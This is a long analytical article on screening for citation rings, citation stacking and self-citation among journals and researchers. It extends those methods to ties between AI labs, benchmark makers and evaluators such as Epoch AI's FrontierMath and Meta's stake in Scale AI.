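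The null model is a simplification, though, because citations often arrive in batches. One survey article can add a hundred references to the same journal, and a Poisson test will flag these as excessive whatever the reason for the article. The blocks also come from the same record that contains the rings, so a ring large and durable enough to get its own block would raise its own expected count and could go undetected. Users of the public *CIDRE* software can supply their own communities instead, but according to the instructions, they should do so only if those communities are not anomalous, which requires knowing what honest behaviour looks like.

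### From excessive pairs to groups

CIDRE next gives each journal two scores. The donor score is the share of a journal's outgoing citations that are excessive and go to other members of its group. The recipient score is the equivalent share of its incoming citations. In the example, *i* has a donor score of 60/400 = 0.15 and *j* has a recipient score of 60/300 = 0.20.

CIDRE starts with every journal in the network in one group. It removes any journal whose donor and recipient scores are both below 0.15, then recalculates the scores of that journal's neighbours, which may now fall below the threshold because the removed journal's citations no longer count. It repeats this until no more journals drop out. The remaining journals form separate groups, with excessive citations within each group but not between groups. CIDRE then discards any group with fewer than 50 citations between its members.

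The invented pair remains after screening. The recipient is well above the 0.15 threshold, and the donor is exactly on it, which is enough because the rule removes only journals below 0.15. The 60 citations are also enough for a group.

Donor journals gain no obvious benefit from the citations they give. Kojaku and colleagues still include them because in some known cases the donor and recipient had the same publisher or editors.

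### How well it matched past suspensions

CIDRE found 184 groups in the data for 2010 to 2019, with an average of four journals each. Kojaku and colleagues checked these against the 46 pairs of journals that Journal Citation Reports had suspended for excessive citation exchange. Merging pairs that had a journal in common left 22 groups. A suspended group counted as detected if it shared at least two journals with a CIDRE group and included at least half of the CIDRE group's members.

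By this standard, CIDRE detected about half of the suspended groups (12 according to the paper's text, 11 according to a figure caption). It flagged ten of them earlier than Journal Citation Reports did, and seven in multiple years before the suspension. It flagged none of them again a year after the suspension, which suggests that the journals had changed their behaviour.

This is a good result for a problem on which ordinary community detection scored zero, but the test was not fully independent. Kojaku and colleagues chose the 0.15 threshold because every suspended recipient had received at least 15% of its citations from its donors, so they used the same list both to set the threshold and to test the screen. Suspensions are also only the outcome of Clarivate's own screen, so the comparison shows that CIDRE can reach many of the same decisions from different data, sometimes earlier.

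Many of the misses came from gaps in those data. The undetected groups had far fewer recorded citations between their members, and for three of them the database had none from the donors in the three years before suspension. Another ring had depended on two papers that were later retracted and were missing from Microsoft Academic Graph. When Kojaku and colleagues put the papers back, CIDRE detected the ring.

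### Groups that nobody had suspended

CIDRE found 159 groups that Journal Citation Reports had not suspended, and Kojaku and colleagues sorted them by what was behind the citations. In 93 groups (58%), a single paper or author made more than 20% of the citations within the group. In another 19 (12%), a single paper or author received more than 20% of them. Another 26 groups (16%) had at least one editor on the boards of two member journals, and 21 (13%) fitted none of these descriptions. The 16% excludes groups already counted in the first two categories, so shared editors may be more common than that.

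Some flags have harmless explanations. Every year the *Keats-Shelley Journal* publishes a bibliography of new work on the Romantic poets. The one for 2015 ran to 42 pages, 40 of them references, and cited seven literary journals 119 times. Without those citations, each journal's impact factor would have been at least 57% lower. Literary journals receive so few citations that one useful reading list can account for most of them.

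Two crystallography journals cited a single paper in a third, *Acta Crystallographica Section C*, 594 times. The paper describes SHELXL, a widely used program for working out crystal structures, and both journals required authors who used the program to cite the paper. Without these citations, *Section C*'s impact factor would have been 22% lower. Crediting software is good practice, and the journals stated the requirement in their public instructions.

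Other flagged cases look more suspicious. In 2019, 52 papers in the *Journal of Mathematical Sciences and Cryptography* cited recent papers in another journal with the same chief editor. Of their 126 authors, 107 had never cited the second journal before. We would expect this pattern if editors were asking authors to add references, but we cannot tell from the citation data whether they did. Kojaku and colleagues also do not report how many authors would ordinarily be citing a journal for the first time.

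"Detecting anomalous citation groups in journal networks" warns that geography, mutual citation between peers and editors' preferences can all produce anomalous groups without malicious intent. It says CIDRE should support expert judgement and should not be used for automated decisions.

### The surgical guideline

One of the 2019 flags shows why an expert may need more than the citation record. Two surgery journals had cited one paper in the *International Journal of Surgery* 483 times. Without those citations, that journal's impact factor would have been 20% lower. The paper was the SCARE guideline, a checklist for writing surgical case reports, and the two journals required authors to cite it.

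So far this resembles the SHELXL case, but the guideline's author was an editor of both the recipient journal and one of the donor journals, and those two journals shared 79 editors. A new edition of the guideline also came out every two years, so each edition entered the impact-factor window as the previous one left.

Retraction Watch's *Controversial editorial practices boost plastic surgeon’s publishing empire* (2026) returned to the case seven years later. The surgeon Riaz Agha had founded all three journals and sold them to the publisher Wolters Kluwer in 2022. That year, SCARE and two similar guidelines by Agha and colleagues received 1,185 citations. These contributed 3.4 points to the *International Journal of Surgery*'s impact factor of 15.3, compared with 16.9 for the top-ranked *JAMA Surgery*. In 2024, 1,509 of the 1,568 papers in one of the donor journals cited Agha's work.

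The rule has a reasonable defence, but Agha had a stake in the result, and Wolters Kluwer dropped the requirement within weeks of the investigation. The publisher told Retraction Watch (2026) that the journals had asked authors to cite every guideline they used, whoever wrote it. Mario Malički, who works on research rigour at Stanford, supports broad requirements to cite guidelines and notes that rankings could easily leave such citations out.

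By then, Clarivate had stopped indexing new papers from six of Agha's former journals while it re-evaluated them. It did so on March 19, a week after the investigation appeared, and said it was concerned about the quality of the journals' content. It declined to give Retraction Watch any details, so the decision doesn't confirm that the citations were the problem. Clarivate eventually delists about 85% of the journals it puts on hold.

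CIDRE correctly flagged the citations as excessive years before anyone acted. But it would also have flagged a guideline whose author had no connection with the journals.

### How Clarivate suspends journals now

To detect stacking, Clarivate calculates what share of a recipient journal's total citations came from one donor journal, and does the same for the citations that count towards the impact factor. It also considers how concentrated the donor's citations are in the two counted years, and whether individual papers in the donor cite almost nothing except the recipient. New journals are exempt, since citations to them are bound to be recent. If Clarivate sees a problem that its suspension analysis does not yet cover, it can publish an expression of concern instead.

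The exact thresholds are not public, but published cases give some idea of them. Clarivate's *Journals Suppressed from 2024 JCR Data (2025 release)* (2025) lists 20 journals, four of them for stacking. *Applied Organometallic Chemistry* supplied 17% of the citations that counted towards the impact factor of *Chemical Methodologies*, and 87% of its citations to that journal fell in the two counted years. For the other pair, the figures were 31% and 83%. Both donors and recipients lost their impact factors. The remaining 16 journals were listed for self-citation, which Clarivate measures differently.

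According to Retraction Watch (2024), Clarivate suspended 33 journals for self-citation in 2020, then ten journals in 2021, three in 2022, four in 2023 and 17 in 2024. The 2024 increase came partly from adding some 7,200 journals to the rankings, so it isn't good evidence that gaming had become more common. Stacking suspensions are rare in any year. For scale, Clarivate's *Journal Citation Reports 2026* (2026) covers 22,643 journals.

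Since 2025, Clarivate has also excluded citations to and from retracted papers. Retraction Watch (2025) reported that this affected about 1% of journals in the first year. The change reduces the reward for a ring like the one CIDRE missed, but only after the papers are retracted.

Journals sometimes dispute a suspension. In Retraction Watch's *Truly devastating* (2023), the president of the Serbian Genetics Society denied that its journal, *Genetika*, had taken part in stacking. In 2018, after Clarivate suspended three economic history journals, Phil Davis asked in The Scholarly Kitchen whether the process was biased against small fields. Davis thought the episode revealed more about Clarivate's methods than about manipulation. In a field with only a few journals, each one naturally supplies a large share of the others' citations.

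### A second test, with worse results

Mohasel Arjomandi (2026) repeated the comparison on newer cases in *Can open citation data detect citation stacking?*, using 1.96 billion citations from the free database OpenCitations and Clarivate's suspension lists for 2015 to 2023. Of the donor–recipient pairs Clarivate had named, 15 could be matched in OpenCitations, and CIDRE detected none of them.

Missing data account for some of these failures. Publishers deposit their reference lists voluntarily with Crossref, a registry of publications, and several donors had no references in the database. A screen that uses open data cannot detect a ring if the donor's publisher has not deposited its reference lists.

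CIDRE also missed two pairs from 2023 that had good data. In one, *Optik* had cited the much smaller *Ukrainian Journal of Physical Optics*, and 99.5% of those citations were in the two counted years. CIDRE flagged the citations as excessive and gave the recipient a very high score of 0.83. But *Optik* is a large journal, and its donor score was only 0.057, so the pruning step removed it. The recipient then lost its excessive citations, and the group disappeared.

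The invented pair shows the same effect if journal *i* makes 2,000 citations instead of 400 and the block totals stay the same. The expected number rises to 22.5, and 60 is still far too many to be chance. But the donor score falls to 60/2,000 = 0.03, so CIDRE removes *i*. That reduces *j*'s recipient score from 0.20 to zero, so CIDRE removes *j* as well.

Lowering the donor threshold to 0.01 does not solve the problem. So many large journals remain that the biggest group has 3,056 members, and CIDRE still isolates none of the 15 pairs. CIDRE does work on stacking between small journals. In the 2015 data, one of its groups consists of exactly *Applied Clinical Informatics* and *Methods of Information in Medicine*, whose editors apologised after the journals were suspended.

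Mohasel Arjomandi's alternative keeps CIDRE's test for excessive citations but does not look for groups of journals. It flags any journal that receives at least 50 excessive citations from other journals, provided these make up at least 15% of all its incoming citations. Over nine years, it flagged 10 of 28 journals that Clarivate had listed for stacking, excluding two that had helped to shape the method. It flagged 3.4% of all 29,611 journals large enough to assess. Listed journals were therefore about ten times as likely to be flagged as assessed journals overall, and five times as likely as unlisted journals of similar size.

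The number of flags makes them harder to use, because 3.4% of 29,611 journals is about 1,000. An investigator would have to check roughly a hundred flagged journals for each one on Clarivate's stacking lists, although some of the others may be real cases that Clarivate missed.

A much simpler rule did nearly as well. It flagged journals that got at least 15% of their counted citations, and at least 50 in all, from a single donor. It caught 7 of the same 28 while flagging 3.0% of journals. Its results did not differ significantly from those of the more elaborate test. The block model still improves the more elaborate test. When Mohasel Arjomandi treated all journals as one block, that test flagged 11.6% of them and caught only four more of the listed ones.

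For a fairer test, Mohasel Arjomandi fixed the list of flagged journals before looking at Clarivate's next two lists. Six of the journals newly listed for stacking were in the data, and one had already been flagged. That is more than chance would predict, but six cases are too few to establish anything.

### Rings of authors

Screens for authors involve a larger network and smaller numbers per person. One approach is to look for a pattern so odd that it hardly needs a null model. Erdoğan, Daniel and colleagues (2026), in *Citation Farming on ResearchGate*, began with a paper that falsely named one of them as an author, which led them to five suspicious ResearchGate accounts. ResearchGate is a networking site where researchers can upload papers without review. They collected 2,988 papers from these accounts and looked for papers with identical reference lists.

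They found 240 groups of such papers. Many of the newer papers appeared to be AI-generated, with co-authors who could not be traced. Some researchers owed much of their standing on the site to these groups. One researcher had 436 citations, 224 of them from papers with duplicated lists.

Erdoğan and colleagues ran the same search on almost 35,000 papers in high-energy physics and found 309 groups, or about nine per 1,000 papers, compared with 80 per 1,000 on ResearchGate. Most of the physics groups were small, and some were artefacts because the dataset omits references to papers outside it, which can make two different reference lists look the same.

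The ResearchGate data may have a similar flaw, because the researchers captured only about a quarter of the references. Some lists that matched in the captured part could differ in the rest, so the count of 240 may be too high, though the largest groups are hard to explain this way. Erdoğan and colleagues also caution that a cited author may know nothing about the scheme, since a seller of citations can add respectable names as camouflage.

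Spanakis, Alexandrou and Spinellis (2026), in *Citation Cliques in Low Impact Journals*, used a broader screen. They paired 9,431 authors who published mainly in low-influence journals with similarly productive authors in the same field who published mainly in influential ones. The first group cited their co-authors 6.7 times as often, although both average rates were tiny (0.004 and 0.0006). The screen then flagged authors who were outliers on a general anomaly test and also scored extremely high on a measure of close mutual citation.

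The two-condition screen flagged 277 authors, of whom 93.5% came from the low-influence set. Spanakis and colleagues call this percentage "Case purity". Readers could mistake it for accuracy, but it doesn't measure how many of the 277 had done anything wrong. It is also high partly by design, because the researchers gave most weight to the features that best separated the two sets of authors. The general test alone flagged 269 authors, and it is unclear why adding a second condition raised that number when it should have reduced it.

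The most suggestive finding is a cluster of 23 authors in which those at the edge mostly cite others and a central figure mostly receives citations, with bursts of activity in 2021 and 2024. Citations exchanged among equals would be more balanced. But a similar pattern could arise when a senior researcher's former students all cite the same foundational papers.

*Trust-Aware Citation Cartel Ranking in Scholarly Knowledge Graphs* tries to identify the reasons for citations by having a language model classify them. It counts a citation as superficial if it only provides background or is included as a formality. Its top-ranked community had 254 times as many internal citations as expected. Of those it classified, 64.2% were superficial, compared with about 58% of all classified citations, so the community is unusual because of its excess of internal citations. The ranking is meant only to decide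 which papers a person should read first.

Reading the flagged papers may not show whether their authors form a citation cartel or a highly specialised research group. Spanakis and colleagues accept that the distinction remains a matter of probability. The ten authors with the highest scores in their study had published between four and 14 papers each, often in small regional journals on subjects such as Korean soil science. Each had between one and five citation partners within the study's sample.

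## Ring screens applied to labs, benchmark makers and evaluators

CIDRE needs a list of nodes and a count of the links between them. Citations are an easy choice of link for journals, because journals publish them and the impact factor counts them. An analyst studying AI benchmarks has to decide what a link should record. It could be a citation from one lab's report to another's, a score that one lab reports on a test another lab built, or a tie of money, ownership or staff between a lab and an organisation that writes or runs tests.

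### Labs that cite each other's reports

The most literal version of a citation screen for AI labs would count how often each lab's technical reports, system cards and launch posts cite those of every other lab. A ring would be a few labs that cite each other far more than expected for their size and subject.

The nearest existing measurement comes from Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), who used Scopus to sort 49,811 AI conference papers by funding source in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*. Industry-funded papers gave other industry-funded papers a share of their citations about two percentage points above the average for all funding types. Gnewuch and Ruas describe this as insularity, but it was the weakest in-group preference they found, behind those of papers with public or non-profit funding and papers with no funding. The comparison also groups all companies together,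 so it could miss a ring of two or three labs.

Their other test uses a simple null model, in which each group of papers receives citations in proportion to its size. Industry funded 4,801 of the papers, or 9.6%, so under this model those papers should receive 9.6% of the citations. By 2021 they were receiving more than expected. One innocent cause is PyTorch, a programming library from Meta that researchers across the field use and cite. As with SHELXL, a null model based only on the number of papers cannot account for such citations.

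The most important documents for benchmarks are largely missing from such databases. Gnewuch and Ruas note that Meta released its LLaMA report only on a preprint server and that OpenAI published its GPT-4 report on its own website. Anyone screening labs' reports would first have to collect them and extract the references.

Citations can raise a journal's impact factor, but they do not raise a model's benchmark score. Even with perfect data, proof of a citation ring among labs would therefore be evidence about their reputations, not about inflated results. When OpenAI copied Anthropic's figures into its own launch table, the scores did not change, but any errors in them reached more readers.

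### Why eight labs are too few

Numbers also pose a problem for any screen that uses labs as nodes. Suppose eight labs publish reports and an analyst counts the citations between them over a year. Each lab can cite seven others, which gives 8 × 7 = 56 directed pairs. Suppose also that the null model expects one citation per pair, the lowest expectation CIDRE allows.

CIDRE's correction for multiple tests means that a lone unusual pair must have a probability of no more than 0.01/56, or about 0.00018. Under a Poisson distribution with a mean of 1, the probabilities are:

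| Citations from one lab to another | Probability by chance |
|---|---|
| 5 or more | 0.0037 |
| 6 or more | 0.0006 |
| 7 or more | 0.00008 |

A lone pair therefore needs at least seven citations to be flagged, seven times the expected number. Six are enough only if at least four pairs reach that level, because the correction becomes less strict as more pairs stand out. CIDRE would still discard the flagged pair, since it ignores groups with fewer than 50 citations between their members. An analyst would have to lower that limit without a list of past suspensions to guide the choice.

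A ring in such a small network also distorts the expected count. Suppose that every lab cites every other lab once, for a total of 56 citations, and that three labs then start citing each other seven times each. The total rises to 92, and each of the three now makes 19 citations and receives 19. If the null model puts all eight labs in one block, the expected count between two ring members becomes

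19 × 19 / 92 ≈ 3.9.

The probability of seven or more citations is now about 10%, so the screen flags nothing. The three labs could cite each other 50 times per pair and still pass, because the expected count rises towards two-thirds of the actual count. Among thousands of journals, the same 36 extra citations would hardly affect the totals.

Using individual reports as nodes would produce more pairs but add little information. The same people often write a lab's successive reports from the same template, so ten reports that cite a rival may reflect a single decision.

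### Labs that report on each other's benchmarks

A link could instead record that one lab published a score on a test that another lab built. Anthropic's results on SWE-bench Verified would count as a link to OpenAI, which released that test. This kind of link bears more directly on the score, because whoever builds a test chooses the tasks, decides what counts as success and sees the answers first. In a ring, a few labs would build tests that suited one another's models and report the results, while other labs ignored those tests.

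Some of the data already exist. Reuel and colleagues list how many models and benchmarks each reporting organisation in their collection covers. *Harder Than the Task* (2026) identified 166 benchmarks in labs' model cards, the documents that describe a model at release. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) used the headline tables from five 2026 releases by Anthropic, OpenAI, Zhipu, Moonshot and MiniMax, and merged different names for the same test.

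It is harder to find out who ran each test. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) classifies the scores on 64 benchmarks by who produced them, but leaves some scores unattributed, including all 172 entries for ARC-AGI-2, a well-known reasoning test.

*Emergent evaluation hubs in a decentralizing large language model ecosystem* (Cebrian, Kito and Castro Fernandez, 2025) is probably the best source on who built each benchmark. It links benchmarks from a public registry of 248 to their authors and the authors' institutions. To find the institutions, the researchers gave a language model each paper's title and year and asked where each author worked. They did not merge different names for the same institution, and "Unknown / unlisted" ranked seventh among the best-connected institutions, ahead of OpenAI. The registry also excludes benchmarks whose data are secret, which is a serious gap for ring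 screening.

Cebrian and colleagues measured each institution's influence by the citations and GitHub stars (bookmarks on a code-sharing site) of the benchmarks it helped build. They report that one institution holds 31% of all influence and the top three hold 49%. These figures conflict with their concentration index, the sum of the squared shares, which they give as 0.042. A 31% share alone would contribute 0.096. If the index is right, the largest share cannot be much above 20%.

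Influence over benchmarks may well be concentrated, but that would not require an agreement. Cebrian and colleagues simulated evaluators who mostly choose whichever tests are already popular. When almost no new tests appeared, one benchmark ended up with nearly all the attention. Introducing new tests even at a low rate prevented this.

A benchmark that every lab reports resembles a software paper that every crystallographer must cite. Readers expect the score, and a lab that leaves it out looks evasive. CIDRE's null model can account for this, since under it the expected number of links from any lab to a popular test is high.

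Tests that only two or three labs report are harder to interpret. *Automated Benchmark Auditing* kept any benchmark that appeared in at least two of its five releases, assuming the labs had chosen it independently and considered it important evidence of capability. A ring screen would start from the same overlap and test whether the choices were independent. Limited use is also common. Of the 522 benchmarks in *Harder Than the Task*, 454 appeared in only one of its three sources: model cards, industry indices and papers from leading conferences. Two labs that sell coding tools would naturally share tests that other labs have no reason to run.

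Test construction can also favour particular models without anyone intending it. In *Benchmarking is Broken*, Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues (2025) list collusion between benchmark makers and model makers as a risk, but they give no actual case and are promoting their own testing platform. More usefully, they report that the organisers of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, kept only questions that five chosen models had all failed. Those five models were bound to score badly at first, and an equally good sixth model would have looked better than all of them. Anyone who screened the scores for favouritism might flag the sixth model's developer, which had done nothing wrong.

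### Ties of money, ownership and staff

Labs, benchmark makers and evaluators can be mapped as a network, much as journals can be linked by shared editors. Two organisations would be linked if one had paid the other, owned shares in it, hired a senior employee from it or given it privileged access to the questions. A lab and an evaluator would form a ring if they were linked and the lab's models scored better with that evaluator than elsewhere.

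Kojaku and colleagues looked for shared editors only after CIDRE had flagged a group. In 2017, for example, one engineering journal's impact factor would have been 46% lower without citations from another. Three editors sat on both journals' editorial boards, and CIDRE had flagged the pair five years in a row.

However, Kojaku and colleagues collected editors' names only for journals in flagged groups, so their figures cannot rule out that shared editors may be just as common among ordinary journals, especially in small fields. Anyone who found a tie behind a suspicious benchmark score would also need to know how common such ties are behind unremarkable scores.

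Ties can also be used to label results without judging them. *Where Do Your Citations Come From?* (Alam, 2026) presents a tool that sorts a researcher's citations by the relationship between the citing and cited authors, such as co-authorship or a shared institution. A planned addition will use a language model to read journals' web pages and identify citations from journals where the cited researcher is an editor. The tool calculates a strict score, which counts only citations from outside the researcher's network, and a looser one, which gives partial credit to those from inside. If the data on a citation are too poor, the tool marks it as unknown instead of counting it as coming from outside.

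The same method would work for benchmark results. Suppose a lab has 40 results from other organisations. It paid the evaluator in 10 cases and has no known tie to the evaluator in 26. The record is unclear in the other four. The strict score leaves out the unclear cases and counts only results with no known tie, which gives 26/36, or 72%. The looser score also gives half credit to results from paid evaluators, which raises it to 31/36, or 86%. The 14-point gap shows how much the lab relies on evaluators it pays. It doesn't show whether those results are too high, and the half credit is arbitrary. Alam makes similar points about citations and warns against using the scores to decide on jobs or funding.

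### OpenAI and FrontierMath

The best-documented tie is between OpenAI and Epoch AI. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them. It has the questions and solutions, except for 50 holdout problems, for which it gets only the questions. Epoch may test any company's models on the problems and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the questions and answers with anyone else. The investor Nat Friedman funded an earlier pilot.

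Epoch also needed OpenAI's permission to name it as the sponsor. Epoch asked before announcing the benchmark in November 2024 and received permission shortly before OpenAI announced o3 on December 20. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know who was paying for them. *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, brought wider attention to the arrangement. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch replied there that the lack of transparency had been a mistake and that Epoch should have negotiated harder. Besiroglu added that OpenAI employees had publicly called FrontierMath "strongly held out", which matched Epoch's understanding. OpenAI denied that FrontierMath data had guided the development of o1 or o3.

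OpenAI reported that o3 solved about 25% of the problems. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed the score was legitimate but said Epoch could not vouch for it until it ran its own test. Epoch was still preparing the holdout set, so the main safeguard was not in place when OpenAI published the score.

A lab could keep a promise not to train on a test's problems and still use them to raise its score. Commenters on LessWrong pointed out that a lab with its own copy of a test can run it as often as it likes and use the scores to choose between experimental versions of a model. One contributor doubted that anyone could check a promise not to train on the problems, even if OpenAI put it in writing.

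Branford and Kraft argue that behaviour of this kind "invalidates the very idea of AI evaluation", although they accept that widespread intentional misconduct is hard to prove. Their claim goes too far, because a developer with access to the answers may still earn its score honestly, even though readers can no longer tell from the score alone. The contract shows that OpenAI had an opportunity that its rivals lacked. Showing that OpenAI used it would require evidence about the score itself, such as a much worse result on problems whose answers OpenAI had never seen.

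Mistakes in the answer key might provide such evidence. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that in June 2026 Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, after finding errors in 42% of the benchmark. If a model had often matched the key's wrong answers, it might have had access to the key, or it might have made the same natural mistakes as the problem writers.

The same page now discloses that OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it. Epoch AI sets different terms on its page for *FrontierMath* Open Problems, a newer set of unsolved problems. It sells access to the programs that check solutions, and commits to treating all buyers alike and giving none exclusive rights. A screen would still record each buyer's payment, but no buyer would have an advantage over the others. Labs that could not afford the fee would still be worse off.

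### An evaluator with several clients

OpenAI is not the only lab that has worked with Epoch. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists collaborations and consulting work with four developers of leading models:

| Lab | Work with Epoch AI |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Developing FrontierMath (2024–25); an audit of FrontierMath's data and a verifier for Open Problems (2026) |
| Google DeepMind | A joint report (2024–25); model evaluations (2025); testing its AI co-mathematician on FrontierMath (2026) |
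| xAI | Model evaluations (2025) |
| Anthropic | A small pilot for a new benchmark (2024) |

Epoch does not publish the amounts for this work, and it may leave out engagements worth less than $30,000. It does publish the amounts of most large donations, including $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving in October 2026. It also holds AI and semiconductor stocks as part of a diversified portfolio, so it has a small financial interest in the industry whose products it tests.

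A screen that only counted ties would put Epoch near the centre of the network. But an evaluator that works for four competitors, like an accounting firm with many clients, has less reason to favour any one of them than an evaluator paid by only one. Counting each tie as one link would also hide the most important difference between them. A lab that pays for a test run gets a score, while the FrontierMath contract gave OpenAI ownership of the questions.

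Disclosure creates the same bias here as it does with test setups. Epoch has many recorded ties partly because it publishes a list of them and has committed to disclosing industry sponsorship and data access. An evaluator that published nothing would look more independent, as FrontierMath did until December 2024.

### Meta's stake in Scale AI

Scale AI is partly owned by one of the labs it tests. O'Brien (2025), in *Meta ramps up AI efforts by paying $14.3 billion*, reported in June that Meta was buying 49% of the company and hiring its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to work on "superintelligence". Axios, in *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025), put the price at around $15 billion and said the shares had no voting rights. Scale was best known for labelling training data for AI companies, including Google and OpenAI, but it also builds tests and publishes rankings.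 It says it introduced 15 benchmarks and published more than 450 evaluations in 2025.

Scale's interim chief executive, Jason Droege, told Bloomberg that Meta, a client since 2019, was a customer like any other. "There's no preferential access that they have to anything," he said in *Scale AI CEO Stresses Startup’s Independence After Meta Deal* (2025). In September 2025, Scale expanded its evaluation work with SEAL Showdown, a public ranking based on users' votes. Bloomberg's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* (2025) presented it as a competitor to Chatbot Arena.

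Scale's rankings show roughly how hard it is to draw a conclusion from a tie between a lab and a benchmark maker. In autumn 2026, Scale Labs' website displayed 19 leaderboards. Meta's Muse models led five (crisis support, asking clarifying questions, tool use, finance and law), other companies' models led 12, and two leaderboards did not name the leader. Meta took all of the top three places in crisis support, finance and law, but none of the top three in the five software-engineering rankings.

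The number of leaderboards Meta should be expected to lead depends on the quality of its models, which is what the leaderboards are supposed to measure. If Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had equally good models, each would lead about four of the 17 leaderboards with a named leader, and Meta's five would be unremarkable, but there is no reason to assume this. An analyst would need scores for the same models on similar tests from evaluators in which Meta has no stake.

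Scale keeps some of its test sets private and features a model only the first time the model's developer encounters the prompts. These rules make it harder for a lab to train on the questions, but they do not stop an evaluator from choosing subjects in which a particular lab is strong.

A gap in Meta's favour could also have an innocent cause. If Scale's experts helped prepare Meta's training data in finance and law, the models might have learned what those experts consider a good answer. The models would then do well when similar experts wrote the marking criteria, even if nobody had leaked a question or agreed to raise a score.

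## Self-citation screens and self-reported scores

To find a ring, an analyst has to find a connection between at least two parties. Self-citation involves only one, and it is easy to count because the same name appears on both papers. The closest equivalent in AI is a self-reported score, which a developer measures and publishes for its own model. Both practices are normal, so a screen for either needs a way to decide what amount is excessive.

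### How much self-citation is normal

Researchers often study one subject for decades and cite their earlier papers to show where a method or result came from. *A standardized citation metrics author database annotated for scientific field* (2019) counts a self-citation whenever the citing and cited papers share an author. For example, if a paper by 12 authors has 102 citations, and 24 come from papers by one or more of the 12, the other 78 are from outsiders. Among the top 100,000 authors, the median self-citation rate for 1996 to 2017 was 12.7%. The highest was 93.8%, and 1,085 authors had rates above 40%.

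Rates also differ between fields. Ioannidis and Maniadis looked at the most-cited 2% of authors in each field and calculated the self-citation rates that only 5% and 1% of them exceed:

| Field | Rate that 5% exceed | Rate that 1% exceed |
|---|---|---|
| Economics and business | 16.6% | 24.2% |
| Clinical medicine | 22.1% | 29.3% |
| Information and communication technologies | 31.4% | 49.8% |
| Mathematics and statistics | 37.7% | 56.0% |
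| Physics and astronomy | 40.6% | 52.7% |

A self-citation rate of 30% would be extreme for an economist but unremarkable for a physicist. Young scientists can also have a median rate three times that of very senior ones, presumably because few other people have had time to notice their work.

### Citations from a small circle

A self-citation rate misses a ring whose members cite one another instead of themselves. Evdaimon, Ioannidis and colleagues (2024), in *Metrics to Detect Small-Scale and Large-Scale Citation Orchestration*, therefore counted how many citing authors account for half of a researcher's citations. They found the person who wrote the most citing papers, set those papers aside, and repeated this with the remaining papers until they had covered half of the citations.

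The median count was 36 people among 1.3 million researchers with at least 1,000 citations each, and only about 1% had fewer than five. Evdaimon and colleagues left physics and astronomy out of these figures because that field supplied 73% of the lowest 1% when they included it. Particle physicists write papers in huge teams, so one name can appear on a large share of the papers that cite a colleague. Mathematicians were still overrepresented, making up 0.6% of all the researchers examined but 9.4% of those in the lowest 1%.

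Another of their indicators looks for citations meant to raise the h-index, the largest number *h* for which a researcher has *h* papers with at least *h* citations each. An h-index of 20 requires at least 400 citations, but most researchers who reach it have far more, because their popular papers collect citations that don't raise the index. The indicator is the ratio of total citations to *h*². Its median was 4.11, and 1% of researchers were below 2.45. Someone with an h-index of 20 and 900 citations has a ratio of 2.25, so the screen would flag them. Chemists and agricultural scientists were more than twice as common in the lowest 1% as among all the researchers examined. Evdaimon and colleagues accept that no cut-off on these indicators can identify deliberate gaming.

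### A jump after a new rule

An analyst can avoid choosing a limit by checking whether behaviour changes after a new incentive. Baccini, De Nicolao and Petrovich (2019), in *Citation gaming induced by bibliometric evaluation*, did this for Italy. After a reform in 2010, anyone seeking a professorship there needed a national qualification. Candidates in the sciences had to pass thresholds on at least two of three measures: articles, citations and h-index. The first thresholds were the median values among people who already held the rank. Self-citations counted towards the thresholds.

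Baccini and colleagues measured "inwardness", the share of citations to a country's papers that come from papers with an author in the same country. The measure captures both self-citations and domestic rings, without the need to identify the rings' members. They compared Italy with ten other rich countries from 2000 to 2016.

Italy's inwardness rose from 20.62% to 30.73%, which took it from sixth place to second, behind the United States. Of that increase, 1.8 points came before 2008 and 8.29 came between 2008 and 2016, when Italy's rise was more than four points above the group's average. In the second period, Italy had the largest increase in 23 of 27 fields.

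Baccini and colleagues considered two innocent explanations. The first is international collaboration, which raises inwardness because a citation to a French–Italian paper from either country counts as domestic for that country. But Italy's collaboration rate was among the lowest in the group and did not jump. The second is that Italian researchers might have moved into narrower specialties where they mostly read each other. The study has no direct evidence against this, but it seems unlikely that researchers in so many fields would do so at once, and only in Italy.

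Inwardness began to accelerate around 2010, slightly before the new rules applied, because the study dates each citation by the year of the cited paper. For example, a 2012 citation to a 2009 paper raises the figure for 2009. This method is reasonable, but it means the data cannot show exactly when researchers changed their behaviour.

A more serious doubt comes from the humanities and social sciences, where candidates faced thresholds for publications, not citations. Yet both fields are among the 23 in which Italy's inwardness rose the most. Baccini and colleagues warn that their database covers these fields poorly. The increase might also have spilled over from the sciences, or something else might have caused part of the national rise. Baccini and colleagues cite better evidence from an earlier study by Seeber and colleagues, which found that scientists in four Italian research areas who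 needed the qualification cited themselves significantly more after 2010. Gaming probably explains some of Italy's rise, but the national figures do not show how much.

### Scoring 2,380 institutions

Ioannidis, Baas and colleagues (2026), in *Science-wide mapping of institutions based on affiliated authors' impact and research integrity*, applied a percentile rule to universities, research institutes and companies. They started with 10.9 million authors in Scopus, Elsevier's citation database, and kept those who first published in 1980 or later and had at least 40 publications, including at least five as the sole, first or last author. They ranked the 2,380 institutions with at least 100 such authors.

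The ranking starts from the share of these authors who are top-cited, which usually means in the top 2% of their subfield. It then adjusts that share for three possible warning signs, which the Research Integrity Risk Index had already combined in 2025:

score = (*T* − [*R*/2 + (*S* − 0.05*T*) + (*D* − 0.05*T*)]) / *A*

Here *A* is the number of eligible authors at the institution, and *T* is the number of them who are top-cited. *S* is the number of top-cited authors whose self-citation rate is above the 95th percentile for top-cited authors in their subfield. *D* is the number of top-cited authors above the same percentile for publishing in journals that Scopus stopped indexing over quality concerns. *R* is the number of retractions that were not the publisher's fault, with each retraction counted once for every author from the institution on the paper. *R* covers a wider group of authors,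 including many who are not top-cited.

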